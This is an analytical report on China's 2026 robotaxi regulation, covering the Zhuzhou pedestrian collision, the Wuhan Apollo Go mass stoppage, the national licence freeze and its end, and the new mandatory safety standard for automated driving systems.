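A collision with a pedestrian tests whether a car can detect a person, predict where that person will go, and choose a speed at which it can stop in time. It also tests whether the car detects the impact and stays where it is. A stoppage like the one in Wuhan mostly tests servers, data links, remote staff and rescue crews, so a company that does well on one set of tests may do badly on the other. Investigators also need different evidence. The Zhuzhou police could learn a lot by testing one car, but inspecting each of the Wuhan cars the next morning might have found no fault.

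After hitting a person, a car should normally stop immediately and stay still until someone has checked underneath it. A Cruise robotaxi failed to do this in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car threw a pedestrian into its path, and the robotaxi ran over her, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. She survived. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and regulators penalised the company for initially failing to disclose the dragging. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

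By contrast, a car that has only lost its data link should leave the traffic lane if it can, so a sensible rule would depend on whether the car has hit anything. That can be hard to detect. A pothole can feel like a collision, and a car that stopped after every jolt would sometimes strand its passengers in fast traffic. Minor contact with another vehicle on an expressway may also justify moving to the shoulder, as human drivers often do. Remote staff can use the cameras to settle doubtful cases, but only while the connection works. If the connection is down, a car that may have hit a person should stay where it is, despite the risk of being struck from behind, because dragging someone trapped underneath would almost certainly injure them further.

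The videos from Zhuzhou show the car stationary with the victim beneath it. Nobody has explained whether the software, a remote operator or the obstruction kept it there. Investigators should have tried to find out, because another Hello car had driven on after a collision the week before.

### Whether Zhuzhou influenced the 2026 freeze

Within three days of the Zhuzhou accident, Caixin reported that the industry feared tighter rules, just as some large cities were easing restrictions. According to a machine-written summary attached to the article, unspecified authorities asked all robotaxi operators to report on the safety of their systems. Yang Yongping of the research firm EqualOcean told The Wire China that local governments might become more selective about their partners and that enthusiasm in smaller cities had already cooled.

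The evidence that the Zhuzhou accident affected national licensing is much weaker. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) and the Reuters summary in The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* tie the freeze to the Wuhan outage, and Fortune also presents it as a response to the outage. Officials at an April meeting of ministries spoke of "recent" safety events, which could include Zhuzhou, but no available source names it as a reason for the freeze.

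The timing also suggests that the Wuhan outage, rather than the Zhuzhou accident, prompted the freeze. China imposed no national freeze in the nearly four months between the accident and the outage, but did so within weeks of the outage. An earlier policy slowdown, which Caixin dates to mid-2024, had more to do with jobs than with Apollo Go hitting a pedestrian that July. Wuhan's taxi companies were protesting about Baidu's low fares, and The Wire China reported that the city reduced its support for Apollo Go as a result.

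The government could treat the Zhuzhou accident as the failure of an inexperienced newcomer and deal with the immediate danger by suspending Hello. That was harder in Wuhan, where the country's largest and most experienced operator had failed. The Zhuzhou accident may have made officials more willing to act in April because it had put two people in intensive care, but they would probably have frozen licences after Wuhan even without it.

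## The April 2026 freeze on new licences

No Chinese ministry is known to have announced a freeze on robotaxi licences. The government's public response to the Wuhan outage was a 14 April order for cities to review the safety of their automated-driving trials. Bloomberg first reported the freeze on 29 April, citing unnamed people. Later accounts often treat the order and the freeze as one measure, although the evidence for the order is much stronger.

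### The order of 14 April

Divisions of three ministries gave the order at a meeting for local authorities. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese car news service, lists them as MIIT's first equipment-industry department, the public security ministry's traffic management bureau and the transport ministry's transport services department. They told local authorities to assess their own trials in light of recent safety incidents, and to identify and correct the problems. Cities also had to supervise tests from start to finish and improve their emergency response. In the longer term, the ministries planned to evaluate the technology's maturity and safety at national, local and company level.

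Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) described the order as a nationwide campaign of self-inspection and rectification. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, adds that the ministries planned rules on liability. It lists the measures as "under deliberation".

Self-review is weak because the officials checking the trials are the ones who approved them. A national evaluation could correct for this, but in April it was only planned. The published accounts give no deadline for the reviews, no standard that trials had to meet and no penalty for failing.

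These accounts do not mention a halt in permits, and the first two do not name Baidu or Wuhan. Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) noted that the meeting followed the Apollo Go outage.

Officials seem to have dealt with the companies separately. Carscoops (2026), a car news site, cites a Nikkei Asia report that the three ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, met eight of the country's largest automated-driving companies and demanded a "comprehensive self-inspection" from them as well. The internet regulator may have attended because officials suspected Baidu's servers or data links, though it also has an interest in the data robotaxis collect.

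### What the freeze covered

According to Bloomberg, the suspension applied to new licences for Level 4 vehicles. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start a new test project or expand to another city. Bloomberg's sources did not know how long the suspension would last, and the article gives no start date.

Companies could keep running their existing cars. The main exception was in Wuhan, where Apollo Go's service remained suspended during the investigation. Pony.ai told Reuters that its services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen were operating normally and that preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were going to plan. Those preparations are compatible with a freeze, since a company can prepare to enter a city before it has permission to carry passengers there. WeRide, another Chinese robotaxi company, also reported normal operations, over an area of more than 1,000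 square kilometres.

Bloomberg did not say whether the freeze stopped a company from replacing a worn-out car, removing the safety operator from a car that already had a permit, or serving another district of a city where it already worked. Pony.ai said in late May that it had expanded from two outer districts of Guangzhou into Haizhu, in the centre. If the approval for Haizhu came after the freeze began, new districts were probably exempt, but Pony.ai did not say when it was approved.

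The freeze also did not stop cities from writing rules. On 6 May, Chongqing's economy, police and transport authorities jointly issued trial rules for testing cars with Level 3 or higher automation on motorways. This does not contradict Bloomberg's report, because a city can publish the conditions for a permit without having to grant one. But it suggests that Chongqing expected testing to expand again.

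### Whether the government confirmed it

None of the three ministries answered questions from Bloomberg or Reuters in April, and Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) stated the suspension as fact the same day, without new evidence. Bloomberg again relied on unnamed people when it reported in July that cities had resumed issuing permits, and MIIT did not respond, as The Star noted.

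James Peng, the chief executive of Pony.ai, seemed to deny the freeze. He told Reuters on 26 May that the safety review had not involved suspending licences. He added that Pony.ai had completed all its evaluations and that its business "has not been impacted".

Peng may have meant that nobody had suspended companies' existing licences, which Bloomberg had never claimed. He may also have meant that the review and the halt were separate measures. If he meant that cities were still granting new permits as usual, he and Bloomberg's sources cannot both be right.

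Peng also had a reason to reassure people, since he was presenting Pony.ai's quarterly results that day. In Pony AI's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), he told analysts that the policy discussions had no direct impact on the business, and he raised the fleet target for the end of 2026 from 3,000 cars to 3,500. The higher target is weak evidence that permits were still available, because a company could set such a target during a short freeze. Pony.ai had just over 1,700 cars and needed about 1,800 more in seven months, or roughly 250 a month. If it could add none until July, it would then need about 300 a month. Some of the new cars were also meant for other countries, where they would not need Chinese permits.

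Bloomberg's account is probably right in substance. Its two reports, published three months apart, are consistent, and neither Baidu nor WeRide denied the freeze when reporters asked. In July, WeRide welcomed a "clear, stable and predictable" regulatory environment, which would be an odd response if permits had never stopped. But the account of the freeze's exact scope still relies on a few unnamed sources.

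### How permits can stop without a published order

Since cities grant most robotaxi permits, the ministries could halt new ones nationwide only by getting the cities to stop issuing them. They could have done this without a formal order. Under Beijing's early trial rules, a group led by the transport commission meets regularly and records its approval of each applicant in the minutes. If the group postpones its meeting or leaves an application off the agenda, the company gets neither a permit nor a refusal it could appeal. In Xiamen, according to the city's industry and information technology bureau (厦门市工信局), the traffic police issue the temporary plates for test cars, so a delay there would keep a car off the road even after the other departments had agreed.

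An instruction at the April meeting would have been enough to start such delays, but some cities may have stopped issuing permits without one. The ministries had just told local officials to look for faults in their own trials. An official who approved another 50 cars before finishing that review would have had to justify the decision if those cars then blocked a road. If enough officials reasoned this way, permits would have stopped across the country even though nobody had formally suspended them. Peng's statement would then be literally true.

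Each additional car needs approval, so a freeze on permits stops fleet growth. Ridership can still rise for a while as companies get more trips out of the cars they have. Pony.ai's weekly paid orders in May were more than double their level at the start of the year, though some of that growth came before the freeze and some came from a larger fleet.

Robotaxi permits also expire. The driverless-car licences that Shanghai gave four companies in July 2024 were valid for only six months, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Four companies secure license for driverless vehicles at WAIC* (2024). If all permits lasted six months and their expiry dates were spread evenly, about half would expire during a three-month freeze, and refusing to renew them would also shrink existing services. Pony.ai and WeRide reported no interruptions, so cities probably either renewed expiring permits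 or had issued longer ones.

### The earlier pause of late 2024

According to Bloomberg, the 2026 freeze was at least the second time regulators had paused permits because of an incident involving Baidu. In 2024, Wuhan residents protested against Apollo Go because they feared taxi drivers would lose their jobs. Regulators froze approvals late that year to calm the public and resumed them in early 2025.

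The first pause was meant to reduce public anger and did not depend on a robotaxi malfunctioning. Delay alone could help, because it gave people time to calm down while the fleet stayed the same size. The 2026 freeze could improve safety only if companies and cities used the time to find and fix problems, because delay alone does not repair a server or improve how a car responds to a lost connection.

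The two pauses were probably similar in length. Bloomberg reported that the first lasted "several months", and the second lasted about three, until cities began issuing permits again in July. The government reacted much faster in 2026, imposing the freeze within a month of the outage. The dispute over taxi jobs in Wuhan was under way by mid-2024, several months before the reported first pause.

The 2024 pause was also more secret. In 2026 the ministries published their order to review the trials, so companies knew that something had changed and roughly why. No comparable notice is known from 2024, and the main source for the pause is two sentences in Bloomberg's 2026 article. Its dates are vague. Shanghai's six-month licences ran out on 4 January 2025, during the pause or close to its end, but there is no published account of whether the city renewed them on time.

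Worries about jobs may have played a part in 2026 too. Bloomberg described Beijing as weighing safety and public resentment over jobs lost to AI against its wish to compete with the United States. A freeze on new cars would have helped with both domestic problems. But the order of 14 April dealt only with safety, and the timing strongly suggests that the outage prompted the freeze.

### The case for halting the whole industry

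The ministries have not published a justification for stopping companies whose cars had worked normally. The best available justification is that these companies might have had the same weakness as Baidu, since they also use dispatch servers, mobile networks and remote staff, and got their permits under similar rules. Their fleets therefore also carried the risk of many cars stopping together, which 36Kr raised in an analysis relayed by Etnews, and few cities are likely to have tested for it.

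Pony.ai's chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, told analysts on the May call that the company's cars can drive normally without a network or satellite positioning and do not rely on high-definition maps. He said that if a component fails, the car keeps driving, chooses a safe place and pulls over. Cars built this way should not stop in the fast lane when a server fails.

A regulator would still need to verify Lou's claim about the network. He also said that Pony.ai's cars have impact sensors and stop right away after a collision, but in the Beijing collision six days later, one of them drove on to what the company called a safe area before stopping. Engineers could check the network claim fairly quickly by disconnecting a car on a closed road. The argument from shared designs therefore supports stopping each company only until it passes such a test.

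Supporters of a broad halt can also point out that until regulators knew what had failed at Baidu, they could not tell which other companies were exposed. Carscoops mentions an unnamed source who blamed Baidu's engineers for sending the cars a command to stop and collect data. That could explain why cars across the city stopped within a short time and why the trouble was confined to Wuhan. The claim fits less well with the car that stopped and restarted several times, and no named person has confirmed it. If it were true, regulators would have needed to ask every company who can send a command to its whole fleet and what checks the command goes through first.

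Critics can answer that the regulators were well placed to find the cause, since they could question Baidu's engineers and demand its logs. Once they knew it, they could have lifted the freeze for companies that did not share the problem. Outsiders cannot judge whether they did this, because neither the cause nor the results of the review became public.

Cities also copy their rules from the same source, which makes a national response more reasonable. The drafts from Xiamen and Shenzhen define road testing in nearly the same words as a draft of the 2021 national trial rules, so anything missing from the national text is likely to be missing in many cities. Shenzhen also encourages its districts to recognise one another's test results, which spares companies repeat tests but means that one weak test could get a company into several districts. And a city that paused alone might have lost companies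 to a neighbour that didn't. The opposing view is that the ministries could have closed this shared gap by adding a test for lost connections to the national rules, and let each company resume as soon as it passed.

### The case against it

The freeze held back companies that had nothing to do with the outage. Pony.ai had completed its evaluations by late May, according to Peng, but cities did not resume issuing permits until July. If he was right, the company waited at least five weeks after doing what the regulators asked. Completing an evaluation may not mean passing it, but a company that had passed would have had good reason to feel unfairly treated.

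Defenders of the freeze can reply that the established companies lost only some time, since they kept their cars, passengers and income. The freeze may even have helped them. Peng told analysts that higher standards would "filter out unqualified players" and make it harder for new companies to enter the market. During the freeze, Pony.ai could keep collecting fares from its existing fleet, while a newcomer with no permits could not carry passengers. The freeze therefore burdened companies without a fleet the most, though they could not have caused a mass stoppage.

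The size of the delay depends on how fast the industry would have grown. Carscoops puts the national fleet at about 4,500 robotaxis in 2025 and cites analysts who expect as many as 500,000 by 2030. To reach that, the fleet would have to multiply by about 2.6 every year, or grow by 27% every three months. If growth stopped for three months and then resumed at the same rate, the fleet would remain about a fifth smaller than it would have been without the pause. Companies could make up part of the shortfall by building cars during the freeze and putting them on the road as soon as permits returned.

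By the same calculation, the freeze gave little direct protection. Without it, a fault that stopped every robotaxi in the country would have stranded at most about 27% more cars by July. The thousands already on the road were the greater danger, and they kept running. Stopping them too would have disrupted services in many cities because of one company's failure, so leaving them alone was understandable. The freeze was therefore useful mainly as pressure, since a company that wants more cars has a strong reason to cooperate with a safety review.

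That pressure would have worked better with published criteria. A company that knows it must show what its cars do when the connection fails can start work on that the next day, instead of guessing what would get its stalled application approved. The ministries' best defence is that they had to act before they could write a careful technical standard, but they could have published a short list of provisional tests during the three months that followed.

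A weaker objection is that the freeze slows learning, since companies learn about rare situations by driving and would get more experience from more cars and unfamiliar cities. The existing fleets kept collecting data throughout the freeze. Lou told analysts that data on what other road users intend to do, one of the most important kinds for training, is hard to get from simple road testing, and that Pony.ai generates it in simulation. With larger fleets, companies would mostly have learned more about running them, and they can learn much of that more safely by rehearsing failures.

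American regulators have been looser than China's in some cases and more targeted in others. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) contrasts China's national halt with the United States, which has no federal safety law for automated vehicles. Bills introduced in 2017 and 2021 failed, and the 2026 version was still a draft in May. Gioino reports that no federal regulation followed when Waymo cars drove past police at a crime scene in Atlanta and blocked ambulances during a shooting in Austin.

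Governments can act against a single company, however, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 but not Waymo's. China could similarly have frozen Baidu's permits everywhere and given its rivals a few weeks to prove that their cars could cope without a connection. That would have addressed the risk that rivals' cars had the same weakness, with much less disruption to everyone else.

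## How licensing resumed and Apollo Go returned to Wuhan

The freeze began and ended without an announcement. The Star reported that regulators finished their review of the industry in late June and that some cities then gradually started issuing permits again, but it did not list the cities. The companies' announcements are more specific about places, but the companies have an interest in showing progress and often leave out the date of the permit.

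### Momenta's permit in Shenzhen

Momenta, a Chinese developer of automated-driving software, received one of the first new permits. On 21 July it announced that it had recently been approved for road testing in Shenzhen, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). Road testing is the lowest permit stage and is done without passengers.

Momenta's Shenzhen permit was still a new licence of a kind that the freeze had blocked, because it added a city to Shanghai, Suzhou and Wuxi, where the company was already testing. The permit is good evidence that Shenzhen was issuing new licences again, but much weaker evidence that officials were ready to put more driverless taxis into service, since a test car without passengers is a smaller risk.

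### Shenzhen's revised rules

Shenzhen regulates automated cars through a city regulation and detailed testing rules written by its departments. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) calls the regulation the earliest local law on automated vehicles in China. Both the regulation and the testing rules changed in 2026. The city passed the first major revision of the regulation on 25 May, and it took effect on 1 July.

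The main change concerns Level 4 cars, which include robotaxis. The original regulation, in force since August 2022, required a driver in cars with conditional or high automation (Levels 3 and 4). Only "fully automated" cars could run without one, and only on roads that the traffic police had designated. Trivium China reports that the revision clears the way for robotaxis to run driverless across the city. The Star describes it more cautiously as an amendment to "explore" opening the whole city and to lower the barriers to entry. On either account, companies still need permits, and the revision did not open every road on 1 July.

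Driverless taxis had already been running in Shenzhen for years. Apollo Go received permission for a paid driverless service in Pingshan, an outer district, in June 2023, according to 虎嗅网. The revision thus partly brought the regulation into line with what the city had allowed under trial permits. Its effect will depend on how quickly the city opens the central districts.

The revised testing rules sort roads into tiers and support fully driverless tests, Gasgoo reported. The tiers presumably let a company start on easier roads and move up. They could address part of the problem in Wuhan if cars had to show they can leave a traffic lane without a data link before driving on expressways, but neither article mentions such a condition.

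Shenzhen passed the revision about a month before the national review ended, so the city was preparing to expand while permits were still frozen. Momenta's approval became public three weeks after the new regulation took effect. The end of the freeze probably mattered more than the revision, because companies could already apply for ordinary road tests under the old rules.

### CaoCao in Hangzhou and Xpeng in Guangzhou

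CaoCao, a ride-hailing company in the Geely car group, announced on 27 July that it had begun tests with nobody behind the wheel in Hangzhou's Binjiang district. According to Gasgoo's *CaoCao Mobility Officially Launches Driverless Robotaxi Testing* (2026), the city had already approved CaoCao for road tests without safety operators in April, making it the first company there with such permission. The freeze has no published start date, so the approval may have come just before it.

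CaoCao may have waited three months for the review to end, or it may have needed the time to prepare. Its announcement shows that driverless testing was going ahead in late July, but not that Hangzhou had resumed issuing permits. The tests are small, with cars running between fixed stations. CaoCao has about 100 robotaxis in the city, and all the test cars are connected to a cloud platform for monitoring, emergency response and remote assistance. After the Wuhan outage, Hangzhou's officials have an obvious reason to ask what these cars do if that platform stops responding.

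The clearest example of a new licence for a passenger service is Xpeng's. On 26 October the electric carmaker announced that it had permission for demonstration operation in Guangzhou, where it is based, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). The article describes this stage as the last major test before commercial operation, but does not specify the number of cars or whether staff must ride in them.

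Xpeng moved quickly from road tests to public trials. *萝卜快跑“趴窝”三个月后，小鹏、吉利为何加速入场？* (新闻眼, 2026) dates its regular road tests to January and its first mass-produced robotaxi to 18 May. *XPENG names robotaxi service XPENG YOYO, moves toward public trials* (Wu, 2026) reports that by August the company had completed more than 2,000 internal test rides in Guangzhou and had approval to test on designated roads with an empty driver's seat. In October it invited the public to join the trials with invitation codes. Wu adds that Xpeng had already run limited paid trials, so it had charged fares before receiving the licence.

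Xpeng went from regular road testing to a licence for paying passengers in about nine months, three of which fell within the freeze. Because it already had a test project in its home city, it could keep building and testing during the freeze. A newcomer without a project would have lost the full three months.

Volkswagen's joint venture in Anhui province announced a permit on the same day as Xpeng, and China Economic Review called both "driverless car permits" in its headline. Volkswagen's permit was for Level 3 road tests in Hefei, which the freeze had not covered, so it is not evidence that the freeze had ended.

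The named permits that most clearly followed the freeze are in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, both in Guangdong province. Other cities may have issued permits without publicity, but "China resumed licensing" is a broad description of what companies and reporters have documented.

### The figure of more than 20,000 test licences

AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues more than 20,000 intelligent connected vehicle test licenses* cites MIIT for a much larger number, more than 20,000 test licences issued "in 2026", which seems to point to a rapid recovery. The article also dates the opening of 57,000 kilometres of roads and 220 million kilometres of testing to that year.

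These figures are almost certainly running totals. At the end of 2023, Wuhan had about 3,379 kilometres of test roads, the most of any Chinese city, according to 黄 and colleagues. Opening 57,000 kilometres in one year would mean adding nearly 17 networks of that size. In August 2024, the Ministry of Public Security gave national totals of 16,000 test plates and 32,000 kilometres of open roads, so growth to 20,000 licences and 57,000 kilometres by 2026 is plausible. The two ministries may count licences differently, so the difference between their totals would not be a reliable count of licences issued in between.

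Even a correct yearly figure would reveal little about robotaxis, because test licences also go to lorries, delivery vehicles and Level 3 cars, and a car whose permit expires may be counted again when it gets a new one. Measuring the reopening would require the number of Level 4 permits issued each month, by city and stage, which MIIT does not seem to have published.

### Apollo Go's absence from Wuhan

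Apart from the freeze on new licences, Baidu's existing cars in Wuhan were off the road from 1 April. 王 reported in late June that Apollo Go's service had also been suspended for corrections in other cities. Passengers in Guangdong began seeing test cars in Shenzhen and Dongguan in late May. By late June, service was back to normal in Shenzhen, Suzhou, Chongqing and Chengdu, but Nanjing, Hefei, Ezhou and Jiaxing still had none.

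王's article calls for some caution because it says the outage was about 60 days earlier, when it was nearly 90, and takes much of its material from social media posts. But the uneven return it describes is plausible, because each city supervises its own trials. That unevenness also suggests that officials elsewhere did not think the fault justified keeping every Apollo Go car parked until Wuhan's investigation was over. They may have known that the fault was specific to Wuhan, or they may have accepted less assurance than that.

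Wuhan residents found rows of the cars under sun covers in out-of-the-way car parks. 数智研究社 reported that most were still there on 9 July. For months, the app listed Wuhan as an open city although the service was not running there. Users learned that no car was free only after entering a pick-up point and a destination. One user was told to expect a match within a minute but never got one. Customer service later said that service across the whole city was suspended that day because of the weather.

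Many residents wanted the cars back. According to 王, a ten-kilometre trip cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary taxi. Users also praised the clean cars and not having a driver who might refuse a fare or ask for more money. Some drivers said traffic flowed better without the robotaxis. One passenger, who was stuck on an elevated road on 31 March and received a half-price voucher as compensation, was reluctant to ride again.

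### The partial return

From early July, residents posted videos of Apollo Go cars driving in Wuhan, some with safety drivers inside. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技 reported that people could book rides in the districts of the Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang. FintecDaily reported that users in the Economic Development Zone completed trips, while in Caidian the app accepted orders but people waited a long time without getting a car.

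FintecDaily describes the area as suburban, with simple roads and light traffic. That fits Caidian better than Hanyang, which is one of the three old towns that make up Wuhan. The Economic Development Zone and Hanyang were among Apollo Go's main areas before it crossed the Yangtze in early 2024, according to 黄 and colleagues. By August 2026 the service was, in effect, back where it had been more than two years earlier, operating on one side of the river without the citywide network that Baidu had advertised.

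Around the time of Baidu's results on 16 November, local authorities told a resident that Apollo Go was carrying out road tests in the Economic Development Zone to prepare for a return to commercial pilot operation in batches, 虎嗅网 reported. This is hard to reconcile with passengers completing rides there in August, and 虎嗅网 also states that service had gradually resumed in some areas. Apollo Go may have withdrawn the August service, or the authorities may have meant only the next batch of cars. Most likely, the August rides took place under a test permit, which can allow passengers on a trial basis, and the authorities did not count them as commercial.

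On any of these readings, Apollo Go had not regained its old position in Wuhan almost eight months after the outage. Baidu's third-quarter report did not mention Wuhan in its account of robotaxi progress, although the city had been the company's largest robotaxi operation. By early December there was no sign of a wider return. Baidu did enlarge its service area and add pick-up points in Shenzhen during the third quarter, so regulators were still letting the company grow in at least one city.

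### What changed in public, and what passengers must accept

In April, Wuhan's transport bureau promised an official notice, which was also meant to cover Baidu's corrections. Neither the corrections nor the cause has been disclosed. A reporter asked Apollo Go about the corrections on 26 August and had received no answer when the article was published.

Cars that returned in other cities now have large blue-green panels and a new card showing where to find the emergency door release and the escape hammer, 王 reported. The card is useful, since at least one passenger in Wuhan had to force her door, but it does not address why the cars stopped.

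On 18 August, Apollo Go also updated the risk notice in its booking mini-program, according to FintecDaily. The notice says that the technology is still being tested and validated, and that the company cannot guarantee that nothing bad will happen. It lists network faults, interrupted communications, hacking and power failures as known risks, and says that anyone who orders a ride accepts them voluntarily.

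The first two risks match what customer service told passengers on 31 March, but the list is too general to count as an admission, since a lawyer would include network faults whatever had happened in Wuhan. The reference to testing may also have an innocent explanation, because other cities may expect a signed agreement like the one in Shanghai's draft rules.

The notice probably protects Baidu less than it appears to. Under Article 506 of China's Civil Code, a contract term is void if it excludes liability for injuring the other party, or for property damage caused intentionally or by gross negligence. A passenger hurt in a stationary robotaxi could therefore still claim compensation. The notice might make it harder to recover money for a missed flight or two frightening hours on a viaduct, which is what most of the Wuhan passengers suffered. It cannot bind the driver of a car that runs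 into a stopped robotaxi, because that driver never agreed to it.

### What would show that the fault is fixed

The best evidence would be a published cause and a test that reproduces it. If a server failed on 31 March, Baidu could make it fail again under the same conditions, first with the old software and then with the new. The test cars should stop with the old software but keep running with the new. Without the run on the old software, the new software's success could just mean that the engineers had not recreated the fault.

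Since the next fault may be different, regulators would also want to know what the cars do whenever they lose contact. If testers cut the link 60 times on different kinds of road and no car stopped in a live lane, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 trials without such a stop, and these would have to include elevated roads.

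Months of trouble-free service are much weaker evidence. Apollo Go's driverless service in Wuhan had run for 44 months before the outage. If such failures occur at random once every 44 months on average, and nothing had been fixed, the chance of seeing none in the four months from August to November would be e^(−4/44), or about 91%. Baidu would need about 11 years without a repeat to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen.

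The limited service makes those months even less informative. A small fleet puts little load on the servers, so a fault that appears only when many cars are busy would stay hidden. Safety drivers can also move a stalled car before anyone else notices. Baidu could test its servers with simulated traffic from 1,000 cars and have safety drivers record each time they move a stalled car.

Accident statistics do not settle the matter either. In November, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, claimed that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Even if he is right, an outage that stops 100 cars and injures nobody would hardly change an injury rate.

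The return of service shows that officials were at least partly satisfied, and they have presumably seen evidence that the public has not. But they let Apollo Go back in only a few districts and with safety drivers in some cars, as they might if they were still unsure the problem was fixed. Allowing cars without safety drivers back on the Second and Third Ring Roads would be a stronger sign of confidence. Even then, outsiders would have to rely on the officials' judgement until Wuhan publishes the findings it promised in April.

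## The new national safety standard and the draft road traffic law

When Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August 2026, China had no mandatory national standard in force for what a driverless car must do if it loses its connection. One is due to take effect on 1 July 2027, and it should make a stop in a fast lane much harder to justify. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would make manufacturers answerable to the police for violations that occur while their cars are in automated mode. But both sets of rules mostly address individual cars, and the Wuhan outage was serious because about 100 cars stopped at the same time.

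### Which vehicles the standard covers

China's market regulator and its standards administration issued GB 44721-2026, *Safety requirements for automated driving system*, on 30 July 2026. The standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles but excludes automated parking, according to MIIT's announcement (2026).

The prefix "GB" marks a mandatory national standard and "GB/T" a recommended one. Companies may not produce, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial online guide. The new standard replaces a recommended one, GB/T 44721-2024. The older standard already covered "fallback", meaning what happens when the system can no longer drive normally, according to Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024).

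New models must comply from the day the standard takes effect. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the June draft would give already approved models another 13 months, until 1 August 2028. Four agencies began a one-year enforcement campaign on 27 August 2026. Among other things, they are checking whether companies have tested their automated driving functions adequately, protected their cloud platforms and kept complete logs.

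The compliance dates depend on type approval, MIIT's procedure for clearing a vehicle model for production and sale. Robotaxis in demonstration operation can run on temporary plates under a city permit and might never need type approval. The standard may therefore not apply directly to the kind of service that failed in Wuhan. Cities could close this gap by making compliance a condition of their permits. A company that wants to start full commercial operation in Shanghai will need national approval for its vehicles anyway.

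### The competent and attentive driver

An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive person doing the same driving, and must not create unreasonable risks for its users or anyone else on the road. The first requirement is stricter than being safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

As a hypothetical example, suppose attentive drivers cover 90% of all kilometres and cause 60% of accidents. Their accident rate is then 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about two thirds of the average. A robotaxi with 20% fewer accidents than the average driver would still fall short of the standard. Claims such as Robin Li's, that Apollo Go is about ten times as safe as human drivers, therefore need a definition of "human drivers".

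The benchmark works well for a single car. A car that stops in a fast lane only because it has lost its connection does not meet the benchmark, and it also fails Bryant Walker Smith's test for Level 4.

It works less well for a fleet. In the earlier example of 500 cars, a shared fault stopped every car once in 11 years of continuous driving. For a private car, that would be a very good record. Each robotaxi could therefore be as reliable as a human-driven car while the fleet as a whole still blocked a city's traffic. The ban on unreasonable risk might cover this, but only if inspectors consider what happens when all the cars stop at once.

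A plan that nine agencies issued in September 2026 sets a more ambitious goal, which is for automated vehicles to be substantially safer than human drivers by 2030. This is an industrial policy goal, and a company can't fail an inspection for missing it.

### Safety management and the safety file

Much of the standard concerns the manufacturer's organisation. The manufacturer must have a safety policy, manage risks, check that its safety measures work and keep improving them. These duties apply from design and production through the cars' time on the road. During development, the manufacturer must carry out simulation, track and road tests, and have the staff and equipment to do them properly.

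This process should identify hazards such as server failure. Cruise's cars repeatedly lost contact with their servers in 2022, so a manufacturer could hardly call such a failure unforeseeable. It would have to estimate how often its servers might fail, decide what the cars should do when they do, and check after deployment that the cars do it.

The manufacturer makes its case in a safety file, which Internet Info Agency says must be structured as claim, argument and evidence. For example, a company might claim that a car that loses its data link on an expressway will leave the traffic lane. It could argue that the car can do this because the route, the map and all the driving software are on board. The evidence would be records of tests in which engineers cut the link at different speeds and on different roads, including some without a hard shoulder.

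This format makes weak reasoning easier to find. If the company had cut the link only on quiet streets, an inspector could see at once that the evidence did not support a claim about expressways. A hazard the company never thought of is harder to spot, because the file may contain no claim about it. Inspectors are supposed to check the file for completeness as well as robustness, and how well they can do so depends largely on whether they know which hazards to look for. After the Wuhan outage, they should at least know to look for the one in this example.

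### Track, road and simulation tests

After inspectors review the company and its safety file, an independent laboratory tests the vehicle under three recommended national standards, one each for track, road and simulation testing. On a track, testers can safely repeat a dangerous situation. Road tests show how the car handles ordinary traffic, and simulation can cover thousands of variations that would take years to encounter on the road. The simulation standard, issued in January 2026, also sets requirements for the software's credibility, because a simulator that gets braking distances wrong could make unsafe cars appear safe.

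Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, said in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026) that the test scenarios include electric bicycles, which are common on Chinese streets. Neither Sun nor MIIT's announcement mentions a test that cuts the data link. Without one, the laboratory would have to rely on the manufacturer's evidence for how a car responds to losing the link, the behaviour that mattered most in Wuhan. A test of one car also can't reveal a server fault that appears only under heavy load.

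### Where a car must stop

The standard specifies when a car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and how it must carry it out. According to Sun, a Level 3 car should move to the roadside and stop where it does not obstruct traffic. A Level 4 car should move to "a safe area that does not obstruct traffic", which Sun called the higher requirement. Sun didn't explain the difference, but a narrow strip beside a fast road could count as the roadside without being a safe place to leave passengers.

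On this description, stopping in an active lane does not meet the goal. This is much stricter than the Beijing test draft, which accepted such stops. But the goal is not an absolute ban, and a car whose computer or cameras have failed may be unable to reach a safe area. The dispute over in-lane stops will probably narrow rather than end, and the company would have to explain why its car could not have gone further.

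TechNode reported that the final text of the standard covers remote assistance. Under the June draft, Internet Info Agency wrote, a Level 4 system must manage risks without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself. According to 数智研究社's account of the same draft, if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the system must carry out a reasonable control strategy with its on-board equipment and may not leave the problem to remote staff.

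This alone would not clearly have prohibited the Wuhan stops. If the cars lost their link and an on-board routine then halted them, they did carry out a strategy with their own equipment. The question would be whether that strategy was reasonable. Since the goal is to reach a safe area, stopping elsewhere would be hard to justify for a car that could still detect its surroundings and steer.

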